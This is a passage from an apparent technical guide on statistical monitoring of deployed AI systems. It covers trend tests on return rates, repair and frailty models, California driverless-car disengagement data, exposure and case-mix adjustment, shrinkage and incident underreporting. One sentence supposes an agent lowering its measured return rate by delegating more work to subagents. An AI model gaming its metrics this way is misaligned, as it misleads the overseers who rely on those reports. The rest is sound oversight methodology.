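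*U* = (average position − *T*/2) ÷ (*T*/√(12*n*))

The average position of the five returns is 356 thousand, which is 56 thousand past the midpoint of 300 thousand. With *T* at 600 thousand and *n* at 5, the divisor is 77.5 thousand, so *U* is 56 ÷ 77.5, or 0.72. If the rate were constant, *U* would be at least this high about 24 per cent of the time. A conventional one-sided test rejects a constant rate only when *U* exceeds 1.645.

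Other tests give similar results. The Military Handbook test compares twice the sum of the logarithms, here 6.77, with a chi-squared distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. A constant rate would give a value this low or lower about 25 per cent of the time. NIST also describes a test that needs no model of the trend and counts how often a later gap is longer than an earlier one. Five gaps allow ten comparisons, so about five such cases would be typical, and very few would indicate degradation. The assistant has two, while NIST's table, read in reverse, implies that one or none would be needed to indicate degradation at the 90 per cent level.

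Five returns therefore don't show whether the rate is changing or steady. If later returns kept the same average position relative to the period, the Laplace test statistic would reach 1.645 after about 26 returns. At one return a month, that would take more than two years.

The choice of test can matter when the evidence is stronger. In a NIST example, engineers repaired every fault they found in a prototype, which failed ten times in 1,500 hours, seven of them in the first half. The Military Handbook test gives a probability of about 1 per cent that failures at a constant rate would look this much like improvement, but the Laplace test gives about 9 per cent. According to NIST, the Military Handbook test is best at detecting a power-law trend, while the Laplace test is best at detecting a rate that changes exponentially. Developers should choose a test before they see the data, or they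 may be tempted to report whichever result they prefer.

The Python library reliability runs the Laplace test first and fits a power law only if the trend is statistically significant (see its *ROCOF* page). Because returns are usually few, it seems better to report β and its interval in every case. A developer who sees only "no significant trend" might conclude that the system is stable, whereas an interval from 0.6 to 2.7 shows that returns could be becoming either less or more frequent.

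Companies with many copies of a system can combine the copies' records. Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, adds up the Military Handbook statistics of several systems, which may each have a different constant failure rate. In his example, three systems with six failures between them give a total of 8.89 on 12 degrees of freedom and a two-sided p-value of 0.58, which is no sign of a trend. With fifty workshops, the same method could detect a deterioration that no single workshop's record would reveal.

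### What a repair does to the rate

The power-law model makes the strong assumption that repairs leave the rate where it was. Engineers call this *minimal repair*. *Multiple repairable systems under dependent competing risks with nonparametric Frailty* (2020) gives the example of a car with a broken water pump. Replacing the pump gets the car going again, but every other part is as worn as before. The opposite assumption is *perfect repair*, which restores the whole system to its original condition. *Objective Bayesian Inference for Repairable System Subject to Competing Risks* (2018) gives the engineers' shorthand for the two cases, "as bad as old" and "as good as new".

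With minimal repair, the return rate depends on total exposure since release, while with perfect repair it depends only on exposure since the last return, because each repair resets that exposure to zero. Statisticians call the perfect-repair model a *renewal process*.

Suppose an assistant starts with a rate of 0.5 returns per 100,000 requests, and its rate rises by another 0.5 for every 100,000 it handles. If it is returned at 400,000 requests, its rate has reached 2.5. After a minimal repair the rate is still 2.5 and keeps rising. After a perfect repair it drops to 0.5. Lindqvist also reviews models of *imperfect repair*, in which a repair reduces the system's "virtual age". Halving this assistant's virtual age would return it to its condition at 200,000 requests, when its rate was 1.5. If a new system's rate did not change with use, the type of repair would not affect the rate.

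AI systems can fit either model. Deleting one outdated manual is close to a minimal repair, since the other manuals in the index keep going out of date. If an agent fails more often as its stored memory fills with stale notes, clearing the memory might make it as good as new. Rolling an assistant back to its original release would not make it as good as new if it had declined because suppliers changed their documents.

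Neither model allows for a repair that makes the system better than it was at release, which is what developers usually hope for. They also don't allow for one that makes it worse, as when the engineers in the eight-ticket example restored a set of tools with a faulty unit converter. Developers can handle both cases by comparing the rate of returns before and after each repair, if they have enough returns.

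AI systems also differ from the machines for which engineers developed these models. A broken pump stops, but an assistant with a known fault often stays in use while engineers work on it. Incidents from that fault don't count as new returns until the repair reaches users. Long investigations therefore temporarily lower the count, and a model that assumes immediate repair will slightly underestimate the rate.

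Lindqvist describes a common recipe for choosing between the models. Analysts test the gaps for a trend, use a renewal process if they find none, and use a nonhomogeneous Poisson process otherwise. This is risky with five returns, because the test will usually find no trend whether or not one exists. The analyst would then treat the gaps as interchangeable. The gaps in the example average 110,000 requests whether they shrink from 150,000 to 70,000, which means the system is coming back more often, or grow from 70,000 to 150,000, which means it is coming back less often. Lindqvist credits Ascher and Feingold, whose 1984 book seems to be the first on the reliability of repaired systems, with showing how wrong such conclusions can be.

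### Why some copies come back more often

Copies of the same system can have different return rates for reasons that nobody has measured. One workshop may have poorly scanned manuals, and another may have technicians who phrase their questions vaguely. Statisticians call this unmeasured difference *frailty*. They usually represent it by giving each copy a multiplier *u* that averages 1 across copies, so a copy with *u* = 2 has twice the average rate.

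Frailty can make a system seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose half of the copies have four returns per 100,000 requests and the other half have one, and no copy ever changes. The average rate is 2.5. Among the copies that have gone 50,000 requests without a return, most have the lower rate, and the average is about 1.5. An analyst who pooled the gaps from all the copies would find that the rate falls as time passes since the last return, and might conclude that the system becomes more reliable the longer it runs after a repair. According to Lindqvist, Proschan examined this kind of effect in 1963, but reliability studies may have overlooked it since.

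Frailty also makes counts more variable. Under a Poisson process, the variance of a count equals its average. If the multipliers have variance φ, a count with average μ has variance μ + φμ². In the example, the multipliers are 1.6 and 0.4, so φ is 0.36. Over 100,000 requests, copies average 2.5 returns, with a variance of 4.75 instead of the 2.5 expected under a Poisson process.

This is one source of *overdispersion*, which is more variation in counts than random, independent events would give. Other sources are bad updates that cause several returns in the same week and failures that set off other failures. Pan and colleagues summarise a driving simulation in which researchers injected errors into the modules that detect objects and work out the car's position. A model in which an error in one module raised the error rate in the others fitted better than models that treated each module's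 errors as independent.

To measure overdispersion, analysts can square the difference between each month's actual and expected counts and divide by the expected count. They then add up these values and divide the sum by the degrees of freedom, which is the number of months minus the number of quantities estimated. Purely random counts give a result of about 1. Suppose a system with steady use has 0, 0, 6, 1, 0 and 5 returns in six months. The expected count is the average, 2 a month, and the result is 3.8.

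The simplest correction, called *quasi-Poisson*, multiplies all the standard errors by the square root of this number, which almost doubles them here. The estimated rate stays the same, but a trend must be almost twice as steep to stand out from the noise.

### Driverless cars in California, 2017 to 2019

The best-known public data for trying these models on an AI system come from driverless cars. California required companies testing these cars on its roads to report their mileage and every disengagement (exit from autonomous mode). From December 2017, the reports gave exact dates. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, by Min, Hong and two colleagues, used reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox up to November 2019. Together, the four companies had 482 cars and 479 disengagements. The data are now useful mainly as history and for demonstrating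 the method.

Min and colleagues modelled each car's disengagements as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, with a daily rate equal to the company's baseline rate multiplied by the car's mileage that day. Companies reported mileage only by month, so the researchers spread it evenly over the days. Because cars joined and left the fleets at different times, each car contributed data only for the months in which it was active. For the baseline, the researchers compared three standard formulas from software reliability with a spline, a flexible curve that could follow more irregular changes.

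Waymo's estimated rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 disengagements per thousand miles over the two years, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's appeared to fall much further, from about 10 to 0.1, but all of its events in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day, so its starting rate is a poor guide to the fleet's performance.

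The researchers also tested for frailty and found almost none. The estimated variance of the multipliers was 0.02 for Zoox and practically zero for the others, with *p*-values between 0.84 and 0.997. This could be because a company's cars run much the same software. But the fleets averaged 0.5 to 1.9 disengagements per car, and with so few events a moderate difference between cars would be easy to miss.

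In September 2026, Pan and colleagues published a simpler analysis of the same 479 events. They added up each company's disengagements by month and estimated a steady percentage change in the rate per mile. The two studies are not independent because they share data and one researcher, Yili Hong.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly slope | Overdispersion | Corrected standard error | Monthly change in rate |
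|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | +0.8% |

The slope is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate, so a negative slope means fewer disengagements per mile. The table also shows that the raw counts would be misleading. Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove 2.7 million miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements but a rate seven times as high.

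Before the correction for overdispersion, Waymo's slope was 1.9 standard errors below zero, which is borderline evidence of improvement. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what a Poisson process would predict, so the correction multiplies the standard error by the square root of 2.03, raising it from 0.011 to 0.016. The slope is then only 1.3 standard errors below zero, and the apparent improvement could easily be chance. Cruise's counts varied about as much as expected, so the correction barely changes its standard error, and its slope remains six standard errors below zero. Pony AI has the largest correction, but its slope is still 3.5 standard errors below zero.

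The corrected result for Waymo leaves open whether its cars improved. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 47 per cent a year to a rise of 13 per cent. Min and colleagues estimated a decline of about a half over two years, which is well inside that range. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course in Waymo's case would be to keep monitoring and not report progress.

The quasi-Poisson correction widens the margin of error without explaining the extra variation. Pan and colleagues suggest that events may have clustered in certain months, or that the companies changed their fleets or routes. In the earlier study, Min and colleagues scored their models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. The flexible curve clearly beat the best standard formula, by 13 points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI, but made little difference for Cruise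 and Zoox. Waymo and Pony AI are also the two companies with marked overdispersion, so some of the extra variation probably came from ups and downs over the two years that a steady trend could not follow.

### Why a disengagement is a poor measure of danger

If a car does something dangerous and nobody intervenes, the incident doesn't appear in the disengagement data. Pan and colleagues call disengagement a "human-gated surrogate" for this reason. A cautious driver may also take over unnecessarily.

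The threshold for intervening can also shift. If test drivers came to trust their cars more over two years, disengagements per mile would fall even if the cars drove no better. If a company told its drivers to take over earlier, the rate would rise. These changes look the same in the mileage data as a change in the software, just as more failures and better reporting look the same in a return rate.

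Comparisons between companies are even weaker. Cruise and Zoox tested in San Francisco, where driving is harder than on quiet suburban roads, and the reports that Min and colleagues used did not include speed or road type. Zoox's high rate is not adjusted for case mix, so it may reflect the difficulty of its streets as much as the quality of its software.

Collisions are closer than disengagements to what people fear, but they are much rarer, and it can be difficult to establish who was responsible. Pan and colleagues advise against pooling the two to get a larger sample without an explicit model of severity, because hundreds of routine takeovers would outweigh a handful of crashes.

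Even so, the California reports give an exposure figure for every vehicle and month, so outsiders can apply these models to driverless cars from 2019. They can't do this for the AI assistants people use now until developers publish equivalent figures.

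## Adjusting for the amount of use and the difficulty of the work

The obvious way to measure a car's use is in miles, but AI assistants have no equally obvious unit. Developers could count users, requests, hours of work or tool calls, and their choice can determine whether the return rate appears to rise or fall.

### Choosing a measure of exposure

Suppose the company turns its maintenance assistant into an agent that searches catalogues, fills in work orders and buys parts. The agent averages 10 tool calls per request in one quarter and 40 in the next. Its returns to the developers rise from 8 to 16.

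| Measure of exposure | First quarter | Second quarter | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 500 | 800 | Rises from 1.6 to 2 per 100 |
| Requests | 20,000 | 20,000 | Doubles from 4 to 8 per 10,000 |
| Hours of work | 1,000 | 2,000 | Stays at 8 per 1,000 |
| Tool calls | 200,000 | 800,000 | Halves from 4 to 2 per 100,000 |

All four rates are correct, but they measure different things. A workshop manager who wants to know how likely a job is to go wrong needs the rate per request. An engineer who wants to know whether individual steps have become less reliable might prefer the rate per tool call.

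Longer jobs give an agent more chances to fail. If each call has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the job, a job with 10 calls fails 1 per cent of the time and one with 40 calls fails 3.9 per cent. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which tests agents on tasks of increasing length, describes how small error rates compound. So an agent that hasn't changed would have more returns per request if people gave it longer jobs. In the table, calls quadrupled while returns only doubled, so the agent seems to have improved.

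However, the agent's own failures may cause the extra calls. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, and note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. If the company's agent makes 40 calls because it keeps retrying jobs that need 10, three quarters of its calls are wasted. Dividing incidents by tool calls would then make the agent seem to have improved when it had got worse.

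Many calls also carry almost no risk. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that renamed an account, sent a question to the wrong person and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent.

When use is measured in hours of tool time, slow commands make up most of the total. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of how coding agents use computing resources, found that calls longer than a minute made up 4.9 per cent of Claude's tool calls but 92 per cent of its tool time. Faster servers would therefore raise the return rate per hour even if every answer stayed the same.

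The amount of text a model processes is easy to obtain because suppliers often bill for it, but it is an even worse measure. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examines the instructions that coding agents add to users' prompts. Request sizes grew 7.8-fold in OpenAI's Codex and 2.3-fold in Anthropic's Claude Code between the earliest and latest releases the paper captured. One Claude Code release cut the request from 77,601 to 20,380 characters by replacing 18 tool definitions with a tool that finds others when needed. For short prompts, this change could almost quadruple a return rate calculated per character.

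For most assistants, the number of requests is probably the best starting point for measuring use, because users decide what to ask before the system begins work. The count should include only users' requests, not those an agent sends to itself or to other agents. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, Claude Code delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48 per cent of its sessions. If each delegated task counted as a request, an agent could lower its return rate by delegating more.

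A company that only supplies the model may be unable to count this way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably group requests from its customers' software into sessions. The company that builds the agent on the model usually can, so it is better placed to measure exposure.

Requests still differ greatly in size. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was around 45 seconds and changed little between October 2025 and January 2026. Over the same months, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. A count of requests gives a 45-second job and a 45-minute job equal weight, so developers also need to adjust for the kind of work.

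### Two quarters with different work

Suppose a system has 6 returns in one quarter and 12 in the next. It handles 100,000 simple requests and 100,000 complex ones in the first quarter, then 550,000 simple and 50,000 complex in the second. Based on earlier experience, the baseline rates are 10 returns per million simple requests and 50 per million complex ones.

The expected number of returns is the exposure for each kind of work multiplied by its baseline rate, added up across all kinds of work. For the second quarter, this is (550,000 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000) + (50,000 × 50 ÷ 1,000,000) = 5.5 + 2.5 = 8.

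| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 100,000 | 550,000 |
| Complex requests | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Returns | 6 | 12 |
| Returns per million requests | 30 | 20 |
| Expected from simple requests | 1 | 5.5 |
| Expected from complex requests | 5 | 2.5 |
| Expected in total | 6 | 8 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The count doubles and the crude rate falls by a third, but neither comparison accounts for the change in the work. The *observed-to-expected ratio* divides the observed number of returns by the number expected for the same exposure and case mix. It rises from 1.0 to 1.5, which means there were 50% more returns than the baseline predicts. If the system had stayed the same, the added simple work should have lowered the crude rate to 13.3 per million, but it fell only to 20.

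The evidence for degradation is still weak. If the true expected count is 8, chance alone produces 12 or more returns about 11 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.8 to 2.6. The ratio would also rise if incidents were more likely to be reported.

The mix of work a system does can change quickly. Anthropic's Economic Index report for March (Anthropic, 2026) found that coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations on its Claude.ai chat service between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. The company suggests that winter holidays and new, more casual users contributed to these changes. Coding work was also moving from the chat service to the interface that developers use. Crude return rates for those two months would therefore reflect different mixes of work.

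### Fitting the expected count

With only two kinds of request, developers can calculate expected returns by hand. With more features, they can fit a Poisson regression to a baseline period:

log(expected returns) = log(exposure) + *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a feature of the work, such as its complexity, language or customer. Log(exposure) is an *offset*, a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling the use doubles the expected returns. Pan and colleagues used miles as the offset in their analysis of driverless cars. In the two-quarter example, *a* is the logarithm of 10 per million. The single feature is 1 for complex requests and 0 for simple ones, and its coefficient is the logarithm of 5, because complex requests have five times the rate of simple ones.

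The developers should choose a baseline period with stable counting rules, fit the model to part of it and check how well the model predicts the rest. They should then keep the coefficients fixed and apply them to the amount of use and case mix in later periods to predict returns. If they included a later period when fitting, the model's predictions would include some of that period's extra returns.

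Refitting the model once with the coefficient on log(exposure) left free can also show whether returns rise in proportion to use. A coefficient of 0.7, for example, would mean that doubling the use multiplies returns by only about 1.6. This might happen if heavy users learn which requests the system handles well.

Expected counts are estimates too. Suppose the company derived its baseline from other copies of the system, which had 20 returns in two million simple requests and 50 in one million complex ones. The expected 8 returns would have a standard error of about 1.3, and the interval for the ratio would widen to roughly 0.8 to 2.9. Seventy returns are also too few to estimate the effects of more than a few predictors, so developers can't include every feature that might matter.

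The form of the model matters even with plenty of data. The standard hospital model adds up the effects of a patient's age and diagnoses but doesn't account for how they combine. Van Weenen and Feuerriegel (2020), in *Estimating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance*, compared it with a neural network that does, using more than 13 million admissions to almost 1,900 US hospitals. The network scored 4.1 per cent higher on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. They argue that the simpler model may make some hospitals' care look good when the real explanation is their mix of patients. That is plausible, but better prediction for patients doesn't prove that the hospital estimates are more accurate, since nobody knows each hospital's true quality.

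Similar combinations could affect AI systems. Suppose long manuals double the chance of a return and poor scans also double it, but manuals that are both long and poorly scanned multiply it by ten. A statistical model that leaves out the combination would predict only a fourfold increase, so a workshop with many such manuals would seem to have a failing copy of the system.

Adding control variables can raise or lower an estimate. In Anthropic's March report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. Comparing people who brought the same kinds of task reduced the gap to about 3 points, but further controls for model, type of use and country raised it to 4. Developers who choose variables after seeing the results could therefore pick the estimate they prefer.

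### Shrinking ratios from small counts

The ratio is least reliable for small deployments. A workshop with 0.5 expected returns and 2 actual ones has a ratio of 4, but two returns could easily be bad luck. *Shrinkage* moves such ratios towards 1, and moves them further when the expected count is small.

One way is to give the true ratio a *prior distribution*, which represents what developers believe before they see the new data. A gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 4 has an average of 1 and puts 95 per cent of its probability between about 0.3 and 2.2. Combined with a Poisson count, it gives a simple formula:

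shrunken ratio = (4 + observed returns) ÷ (4 + expected returns)

For the second quarter, this is (4 + 12) ÷ (4 + 8) = 1.33. The prior has the same effect as adding four observed and four expected returns to the record. Under this model, the probability that the true ratio is above 1 is about 84 per cent.

| Deployment | Expected | Observed | Raw ratio | Shrunken ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of the example | 8 | 12 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
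| Large deployment | 80 | 120 | 1.5 | 1.48 |
| Small workshop with two returns | 0.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 1.33 |
| Small workshop with none | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |

Shrinkage keeps the smallest deployments from filling both ends of the rankings. Hospital statistics such as Medicare's adjusted readmission ratio also use it.

Shrinkage makes a small deployment with a serious problem look almost normal. Suppose a workshop's copy returns at three times the expected rate. If 0.5 returns are expected each quarter, it has 1.5 on average, which gives a shrunken ratio of about 1.2. It would need five returns in the quarter to reach a ratio of 2, which has only a 2 per cent chance of happening. A deployment with 8 expected returns that also returned at three times the expected rate would reach 2 about 80 per cent of the time.

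Combining similar small deployments can reveal problems they share. If 40 workshops have 0.5 expected returns each and all have three times the normal rate, together they will have about 60 returns against 20 expected. The shrunken ratio for the group is about 2.7. This only works if the developers group the workshops by something relevant, such as size or type of manual. A single workshop with an unusual fault would still be hard to spot, so someone should read its individual incidents.

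The strength of the prior also affects the result. Replacing both 4s with 1 gives a second-quarter ratio of 1.44, while replacing them with 20 gives 1.14. Developers with many copies can set the strength from how much the copies' true rates vary; a shape of 4 corresponds to a frailty variance of 0.25. Whatever strength they choose, developers should publish the observed and expected counts next to the shrunken ratio, so readers can see how much the prior changed it.

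### Variables to leave out of the model

Some logged variables are results of the degradation the developers are trying to detect, and adjusting for them can hide it. Suppose a system handles a million requests a quarter and users give up on 10 per cent of them. There are 110 returns per million abandoned requests and 10 per million other requests, so the developers expect 11 + 9 = 20 returns. A faulty update then makes the system worse at hard requests, and users give up on 30 per cent of all requests. Returns rise to 33 + 7 = 40, but if the developers adjust for the share of abandoned requests, the expected number also rises to 40 and the fault doesn't show.

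Compared with the 20 returns originally expected, the ratio is 2.0. But if the developers include giving up as a case feature, the 300,000 abandoned requests raise the expected number of returns to 40. The ratio is then 1.0, and the results no longer show the degradation, which is an example of *over-adjustment*. Including retries, running time or tool calls can cause the same problem.

Health researchers have often made this mistake. Obesity can cause diabetes and heart disease, so a study that controls for those diseases leaves out some of the ways obesity kills. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* cites a review that judged 34 of 97 studies "possibly over-adjusted" for this reason.

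Over-adjustment can also exaggerate an effect or reverse it. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated a study of education and breast cancer. In the simulation, education lowered the risk of cancer by reducing smoking but raised it in other ways. Overall, the risk was 2 percentage points higher for women with more education. Adjusting for smoking removed the protective effect of reduced smoking and increased the difference to 13 points.

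A similar error could make a harmless update look dangerous. Suppose a system answers 900,000 of a million requests itself and passes the rest to a person, and all 18 returns come from its own answers. After an update, it answers 600,000 of a million and still has 18 returns. Adjusting for the requests it passed on lowers the expected count to 12 and raises the ratio of actual to expected returns to 1.5, even though the update did not increase the number of returns. Passing on more requests has drawbacks, so developers should report that share separately.

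Smit and colleagues offer a rule for predicting the direction of the error. Adjustment makes the total effect look smaller if the effect that passes through the adjusted variable has the same direction as the remaining effects, and exaggerates or reverses the total effect if the directions are opposite. Applying the rule requires knowing those directions, and the rule doesn't always hold for measures such as odds ratios.

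A good working rule is to adjust only for features that were fixed before the system began work on a request. Task type, document length and customer usually qualify, but the number of tool calls does not. Developers can check doubtful variables by sending the same set of old requests to two versions in a test environment. If the versions differ in how often they retry, retries depend on the version and don't belong in the adjustment. To check whether users' behaviour depends on the version, developers can release an update to a random half of users and compare the two halves.

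Adjusting for the mix of requests is harder, because a system's past performance affects what people ask it to do. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, Anthropic expects people to give Claude harder tasks as it improves. Developers should adjust for difficulty when they are looking for degradation, but not when they want to know whether the system is causing more harm in total, since that total includes harm from harder work.

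### Difficulty that nobody recorded

A broad category such as "complex" can hide changes in the difficulty of the requests within it. In the two-quarter example, complex requests fell from 100,000 to 50,000. Suppose half of the original requests were very hard, with a baseline of 90 returns per million, and half were fairly easy, with a baseline of 10 per million. The average is still 50 per million. If users stopped sending the very hard requests, the remaining 50,000 would lead to only 0.5 expected returns instead of 2.5. Total expected returns would then be 6, and the true ratio would be 2.0 instead of 1.5.

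The adjustment could also make the expected count too low. The 450,000 additional simple requests may have come from new customers with vaguer questions or worse scans. If the true baseline for all simple requests in the second quarter were 17 per million instead of 10, the expected count would be about 12 and there would be no sign of degradation. The developers can then judge whether a 70 per cent increase in difficulty is plausible, which is easier than judging whether the adjustment is "good enough".

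People seem to choose requests that they expect to succeed. Anthropic's January report compares its usage data with tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. On METR's fixed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time when a task would take a person about 2 hours. In Anthropic's data from November 2025, the task length for the same success rate was about 3.5 hours for software that used the model directly and 19 hours for Claude.ai. Anthropic attributes the gap partly to this selection and partly to users dividing tasks into steps and correcting mistakes. Task length in user data is therefore an incomplete measure of difficulty.

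Customers who leave can distort the ratio, just as they distort the mean cumulative number of returns, because they may have been the ones sending the hardest work. The March report cautions that its data include people who signed up a year earlier and stayed, but not those who stopped using Claude. A record of how many customers leave and how many complex requests they used to send would show whether this is happening.

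To check for hidden difficulty, developers can have experts rate a sample of requests from both quarters without knowing which quarter each came from. They can also run the old version of the system on the new requests, with the same documents and tools it had before. If it fails more often than it used to, the requests have become harder. This test needs many more requests to measure rare failures, but a few hundred may be enough to detect a large shift in common errors.

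### Severity and subgroups

The ratio, like a raw total, can hide a rise in the worst failures. Suppose a system is expected to have 12 minor returns and 0.5 severe ones, but has 10 minor and 3 severe. Its overall ratio is 13 to 12.5, or 1.04. The ratio for severe returns alone is 6, and chance would produce three or more only about 1 per cent of the time.

Pan and colleagues suggest measuring risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. This gives severe cases more weight, but someone has to decide how many formatting errors equal one injury. When severe incidents are few, a single case can also determine the result. Counting observed and expected incidents separately for each severity level avoids having to set these weights.

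Severity also depends on where people use the system. A wrong torque setting matters less on a test bench than on a crane. If a company starts selling its assistant to crane operators, the ratio adjusted for the stakes can stay at 1.0, meaning the assistant is as reliable as before, while the number of dangerous incidents rises. The company needs the unadjusted number too, because an unchanged assistant may not be safe enough for the new work. For severe failures, it could use the number of actions that are hard to undo as a separate measure of exposure. Anthropic's study of agents estimated that only 0.8 per cent of tool calls appeared irreversible, although Claude made the classifications.

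Similarly, an overall ratio can hide differences between kinds of work. Suppose six of the 12 returns in the second quarter came from simple requests and six from complex ones, with a ratio of 1.1 for simple requests and 2.4 for complex ones. The overall ratio of 1.5 is an average that depends heavily on the mix of work. With the first quarter's mix, the same failure rates would have given an overall ratio of 2.2. Two deployments with equal degradation on complex work can therefore have different overall ratios because one does more of that work.

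Opposite changes in different groups can cancel out. If one group has 5 returns when 10 were expected and another has 10 when 5 were expected, the overall ratio of observed to expected returns is 1.

Dolin and colleagues propose searching for the group whose performance has fallen most, subject to a minimum group size. They treat finding such groups as an open problem, partly because it requires labelled outcomes. Searching returns takes less work but produces many false alarms. A group expected to have 2.5 returns will have six or more by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Among ten such groups, the chance that at least one will is about 35 per cent. Developers should name the groups they care about in advance and treat any others they find as leads to check against labelled outcomes.

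### When the baseline gets old

A baseline may be out of date if the product has changed. For example, an assistant that once only answered questions may now order parts, so there are no earlier returns for estimating how often orders should fail. A baseline drawn from the early months can also mislead if those months include many faults that the developers soon repaired. The expected count will then be too high, and later degradation will look normal.

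Updating the baseline every quarter creates the opposite problem, because it can hide a gradual rise. If the chance of a return on the same work rises by 10 per cent a quarter, it more than doubles in eight quarters, but each comparison with the previous quarter shows a rise of only 10 per cent.

Developers can keep a fixed baseline for work that has stayed comparable, alongside a more recent one for detecting sudden changes. New kinds of work need their own baseline and should stay out of the long-term ratio until there are enough data. When developers replace the fixed baseline, they should calculate expected counts with both the old and the new one for at least a quarter. If the old baseline gives a ratio of 1.6 and the new one gives 1.0 for the same returns, the drop comes from the change of baseline.

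## Allowing for incidents that go unreported or come to light late

Even with a sound baseline, the observed-to-expected ratio depends on how many incidents the developers hear about. Some never reach them, and others reach them months late.

The number of incidents the developers know of is exposure × true incident rate × reporting probability, as in the earlier formula for expected returns.

Suppose the maintenance assistant handles 100,000 requests a quarter and has 40 incidents per 10,000 requests, or 400 in total, most of them minor. If one in four is reported to the developers, they know of 100.

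| Next quarter | True rate per 10,000 | Reporting probability | Incidents | Known incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 40 | 0.25 | 400 | 100 |
| The company adds a report button | 40 | 0.5 | 400 | 200 |
| The assistant gets worse | 80 | 0.25 | 800 | 200 |
| The assistant improves and the company adds a button | 30 | 0.5 | 300 | 150 |

The report button and a real doubling of failures each produce 200 known incidents. In the last row, the assistant has 25 per cent fewer incidents but seems to have got 50 per cent worse.

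Counting severe incidents separately can help show whether a rise in reports comes from more failures or from easier reporting. People tend to report severe incidents anyway, so easier reporting mostly adds minor ones. Suppose 20 of the original 400 incidents were severe and the developers heard of 18. With the button they might hear of 19, but if every kind of failure doubled instead, they would hear of about 36. This check doesn't work if only minor failures have become more common, or if severe incidents are so rare that a rise from one to two could be luck.

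### Attentive teams and silent users

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters between an incident and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was at fault, keep a record and pass it to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 80 per cent of the incidents that reach each filter pass it, only 26 per cent pass all six.

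A developer's own ticket system can also miss incidents at several stages, and an attentive team misses fewer at several of them. Imagine two companies whose assistants each have 400 incidents a quarter. One reads samples of its logs, answers every complaint and tells users what it has repaired, so it learns of 240 incidents. The other has an email address that its staff rarely check, and learns of 20. If both investigate one known incident in ten, the first company has 24 returns and the second has two. A customer comparing those figures would prefer the negligent company, although the attentive one has had twelve times as many chances to find and remove a fault.

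Rewarding a low incident count makes underreporting worse, because the quickest way to lower the count is to make reporting harder. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that New York's new AI law similarly gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file.

Users also stop reporting incidents when they lose faith in a system, often before they stop using it. Suppose 100 workshops each send the assistant 1,000 requests a quarter. The 20 workshops with poor manuals have 12 incidents each, and the other 80 have two each. That again makes 400 incidents, of which the developers hear about 100. The 20 workshops with poor manuals then stop reporting but keep using the assistant for another quarter, and the developers hear of only 40 incidents in another 100,000 requests. A quarter later those workshops cancel.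 The developers still hear of 40 incidents, now in 80,000 requests, so the reported rate is half what it was at the start, even though the assistant hasn't improved for anyone.

To catch this, developers can track reports for each customer and read a sample of logs from customers who used to complain but have stopped. Short interviews with customers who cancel would also help, though unhappy customers may decline.

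### Estimating what went unreported

The most direct way to estimate the reporting probability is to audit a random sample of use. If experts read 2,000 requests to the assistant and find eight incidents, two of which the developers knew about, the estimate is 25 per cent. But with only eight incidents, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 65 per cent. A useful audit needs dozens of incidents, which may mean reading tens of thousands of requests.

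Epidemiologists have a cheaper method called *capture-recapture*, which compares two incomplete lists. Suppose users report 100 incidents and an automated check finds 80, of which 20 are also on the users' list. Users therefore reported a quarter of the incidents that the check found. If they also reported a quarter of all the others, the total is 100 ÷ 0.25 = 400. In general,

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ number on both lists

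This assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other, but users and software both tend to detect the obvious failures. If that raised the overlap to 40, the formula would give 200 incidents when there were 400. The method also depends on matching records correctly, since a missed match makes the estimate too high.

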